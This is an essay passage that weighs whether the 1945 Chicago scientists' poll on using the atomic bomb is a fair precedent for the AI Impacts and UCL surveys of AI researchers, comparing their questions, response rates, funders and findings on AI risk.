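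The *Bulletin* published the Franck report in May 1946, but the petition remained secret for another decade. A stamp on one copy of Szilard's text shows that the Atomic Energy Commission canceled its classification on 23 July 1957, while Gest dates the release to September 1958. In 1960 Szilard told *U.S. News & World Report* that he would not be too surprised to learn that the petition had never reached the President. The strike order has a declassification stamp from June 1974. Nichols quoted from his letter to Groves in his 1987 memoir, apparently still satisfied with his account of the vote.

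## Is the poll a good precedent for surveying AI researchers?

The 1945 poll is a poor precedent for the best-known surveys of AI researchers, which mostly ask published authors what they expect AI to do or what worries them about it. It would be a better precedent for asking an AI company's staff what the company should do about an upcoming decision.

Few if any writers on AI surveys have drawn on the poll, although many have compared AI researchers with the atomic scientists in general. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a 72-page study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she wanted to check whether Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger, and whether his case held lessons for AI. *When scientists consider whether their research will end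 the world*, published by AI Impacts, describes the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that one bomb might set the planet on fire, and discusses who should decide whether such a project goes ahead. An essay on the website Portside presents the Chicago scientists as a model of responsible conduct for researchers today.

The philosopher Toby Ord comes closest to the idea behind the poll in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), where he says it was a large mistake to shut the scientists out of policy. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told them not to discuss or even consider policy. Ord thinks the government should have commissioned well-written advice from them and made clear that it had no obligation to follow it. His account of the decision to use the bomb covers the Scientific Panel and Szilard's petition but not Compton's poll. The poll was a small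 example of what Ord recommends, though a limited one because the voters gave no reasons.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, mostly conferences, and offered to pay them for taking part. The team received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey asked mainly for forecasts, such as when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that such machines would in the long run turn out extremely badly for humanity, for example by causing human extinction, and 38 percent of respondents put the chance at 10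 percent or more. On three more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, between 41 and 51 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent. Still, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. About 77 percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations. The team asked about attitudes rather than probabilities, and 87 percent of the respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Respondents answered one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their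 own words. The most common worries were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent), while 3.4 percent named existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

These results are compatible, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities when asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern alone.

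The 3.4 percent also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. It put worries about aligning and controlling AI in a separate category, with 4.0 percent, and human disempowerment in another, with 1.0 percent. An answer could count in up to three categories, so between 4 and 8.4 percent of respondents, still a small minority, named at least one of these three worries. But Karanam, a member of the team, gave her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a question about people's greatest worry cannot show that they are unconcerned about everything else.

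Both surveys predate today's AI systems, and researchers' views can move quickly. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060, but in the 2023 survey that year moved up to 2047. Grace's team surveyed researchers again in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote that the results were coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April 2026, is newer, but it too consists of forecasts. Its participants estimate, for example, when AI will usually manage software tasks that take a human expert a full working day.

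### Should a survey ask for forecasts?

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object to how AI Impacts frames its questions. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had "privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

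Grace had defended the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, a few months after the UCL team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). She gave two reasons for asking researchers to guess. First, the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, every AI policy already depends on a guess about the future, so it is better to hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than to rely on those of whoever is in charge. She agreed that the forecasts are unreliable and that it is not entirely clear which catastrophes respondents have in mind.

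The individual answers range from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism, so the UCL team is wrong that the forecasts hide disagreement. Its doubts about researchers' ability to forecast are better founded. Grace and colleagues found that respondents asked to name the year in which machines would have an even chance of matching people at everything put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. If the wording of a question can double the answer, the exact numbers mean little. But this does not undermine Grace's first reason, since very few people who think the risk is negligible would put it at 5 percent under four different wordings.

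The two sides also disagree about whose survey is more representative. Grace puts UCL's response rate at 4 percent and her own at 15 percent. Her figure for UCL counts only the responses the team analyzed, while the figure for her own survey counts everyone who answered any question. UCL's rate rises to 7.6 percent if everyone who started the survey is counted, which makes Grace's rate about twice as high rather than four times as high.

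The 1945 ballot fits neither side's preferred approach. Daniels asked the Chicago scientists what the government should do with the bomb, not how likely an arms race was or what worried them most about the bomb.

### How the surveys compare with 1945

| | Chicago, July 1945 | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 150 staff of one secret laboratory | 2,778 authors from six publication venues | 4,260 authors of AI papers |
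| Response rate | About two thirds of eligible staff | 15% of those contacted | 7.6% of those invited started |
| Main question | What to do with the bomb | How soon and how likely various outcomes are | Attitudes, including the greatest worry |
| Who was behind it | Compton, head of the Chicago project | A research group with philanthropic funding | A university team with UK public funding |
| Who had to answer the result | Nobody, though it went to the Army | Nobody | Nobody |

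Everyone who voted in 1945 worked on the bomb project, but the AI surveys reach people who publish research, many of whom have no part in building the most advanced systems. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research which found that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, and they think their own results fit this pattern. But they compared researchers with the public, and most of those researchers were themselves a step removed from the leading AI companies.

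The little evidence available suggests that company researchers and academics have similar views. In the UCL survey, people in firms were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI and to name hype as their greatest worry (7 percent against 4). The two groups had much the same views on training data. Grace found that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5 percent in both groups. But a researcher in "industry" could work for any firm that uses AI, so none of this shows what the staff of the leading AI companies think.

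The low response rates matter too. In Chicago, immediate use would not have won a majority even if everyone who didn't vote had chosen it. For the AI Impacts survey, the same calculation gives a range too wide to be much use. If everyone contacted had answered, the share who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome could have been anywhere from about 6 to 91 percent.

The real error is probably much smaller, because the AI Impacts team could check for some kinds of bias. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so fear of extinction probably prompted few people to respond. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suggests in Scientific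 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract more junior people, which may be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the risk people estimated. Daniels couldn't make such checks because he recorded only the voters' choices.

**What is asked.** Forecasts are not a substitute for asking what people want done. Two researchers may both see a 10 percent chance of extinction, yet one wants to stop building more powerful systems and the other wants to build them first and more carefully. The AI surveys do contain a few questions that resemble the 1945 ballot. AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and by coincidence it too offered five options:

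| Pace of AI progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Among the AI researchers, 35 percent preferred slower progress and 39 percent preferred faster, so the result doesn't clearly favor either policy. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. No single company or government can bring that about, and the fear of falling behind is one of the main reasons not to slow down. The Chicago voters didn't need this assumption because only their own government had the bomb.

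Other questions have produced clearer majorities. In the AI Impacts survey, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In the UCL survey, more than 65 percent wanted limits on the text and images that companies may use to train AI, either by requiring the creator's permission or by letting creators opt out. O’Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. Asked to choose, 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. This question is closer in form to the Chicago poll, but "acceptable" is at least as vague as "military demonstration", and hardly anyone would say they opposed an acceptable balance.

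Survey methods have improved since 1945. Before each survey, the AI Impacts team has people answer the questions while thinking aloud, to learn how they interpret them. It also gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups. Either technique would probably have revealed that "military demonstration" could mean very different things.

Compton ordered the Chicago poll and could pass its result on to the government. The AI surveys had no comparable sponsor. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the AI Impacts team, and UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, funded the UCL team. None of these funders runs an AI company or decides what one may release. The advantage is that both teams could publish their results without anyone's permission, whereas the public had to wait until 1948 to read about the Chicago vote.

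The Chicago poll had an official client, but this did not help the scientists much, because nobody had promised to read the result by a certain date or to reply to it. A company or government that polled AI researchers could make both promises in advance and still be free to reject their recommendations.

### How far does the analogy go?

The best argument for the precedent is that in both cases a few prominent people have spoken for a much larger group. The 1945 poll showed that the four members of the Scientific Panel did not represent the Chicago laboratory. In its first report, the UCL team made a similar complaint about AI, writing that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). A ballot is a good way to find out whether leaders share their staff's views, even if nobody acts on the result.

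The case against using the poll as a precedent begins with differences that Ord lists: the world is not in a total war, AI is not primarily a weapon, and several companies are developing it instead of a few national programs. Researchers also face company confidentiality instead of wartime secrecy. Outside surveyors could not have polled the Met Lab because they did not know what it was making. They can write to AI researchers, but companies usually keep their plans confidential, so outsiders may not know which decisions to ask about. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies take over more of AI research, the companies' interest in secrecy could make researchers harder to reach.

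Researchers may also fear for their jobs if they tell an outsider what they believe. There was a similar worry in 1945. Ord writes that the petition encouraged Groves to fire many of its signers, although Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The poll carried less risk than the petition because each voter put only a number in an envelope. A company could copy this part of the 1945 method almost unchanged.

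Money is a bigger difference. The Chicago scientists' pay did not depend on whether the government demonstrated the bomb or dropped it on a city. Many employees of AI companies own shares or options in them, so delaying a product could cost them money. A large vote for delay would therefore be hard to dismiss, but a large vote for going ahead would be weak evidence that going ahead is safe.

Finally, the Chicago scientists voted on one decision, which the government carried out within weeks. AI companies repeatedly decide what to train, what to release and when to stop, and no single poll could cover all of these decisions. But a poll that comes too late for one decision may still inform the next, and repeated polls can show how opinion is changing. The share of AI Impacts respondents who wanted a higher priority for safety research rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.
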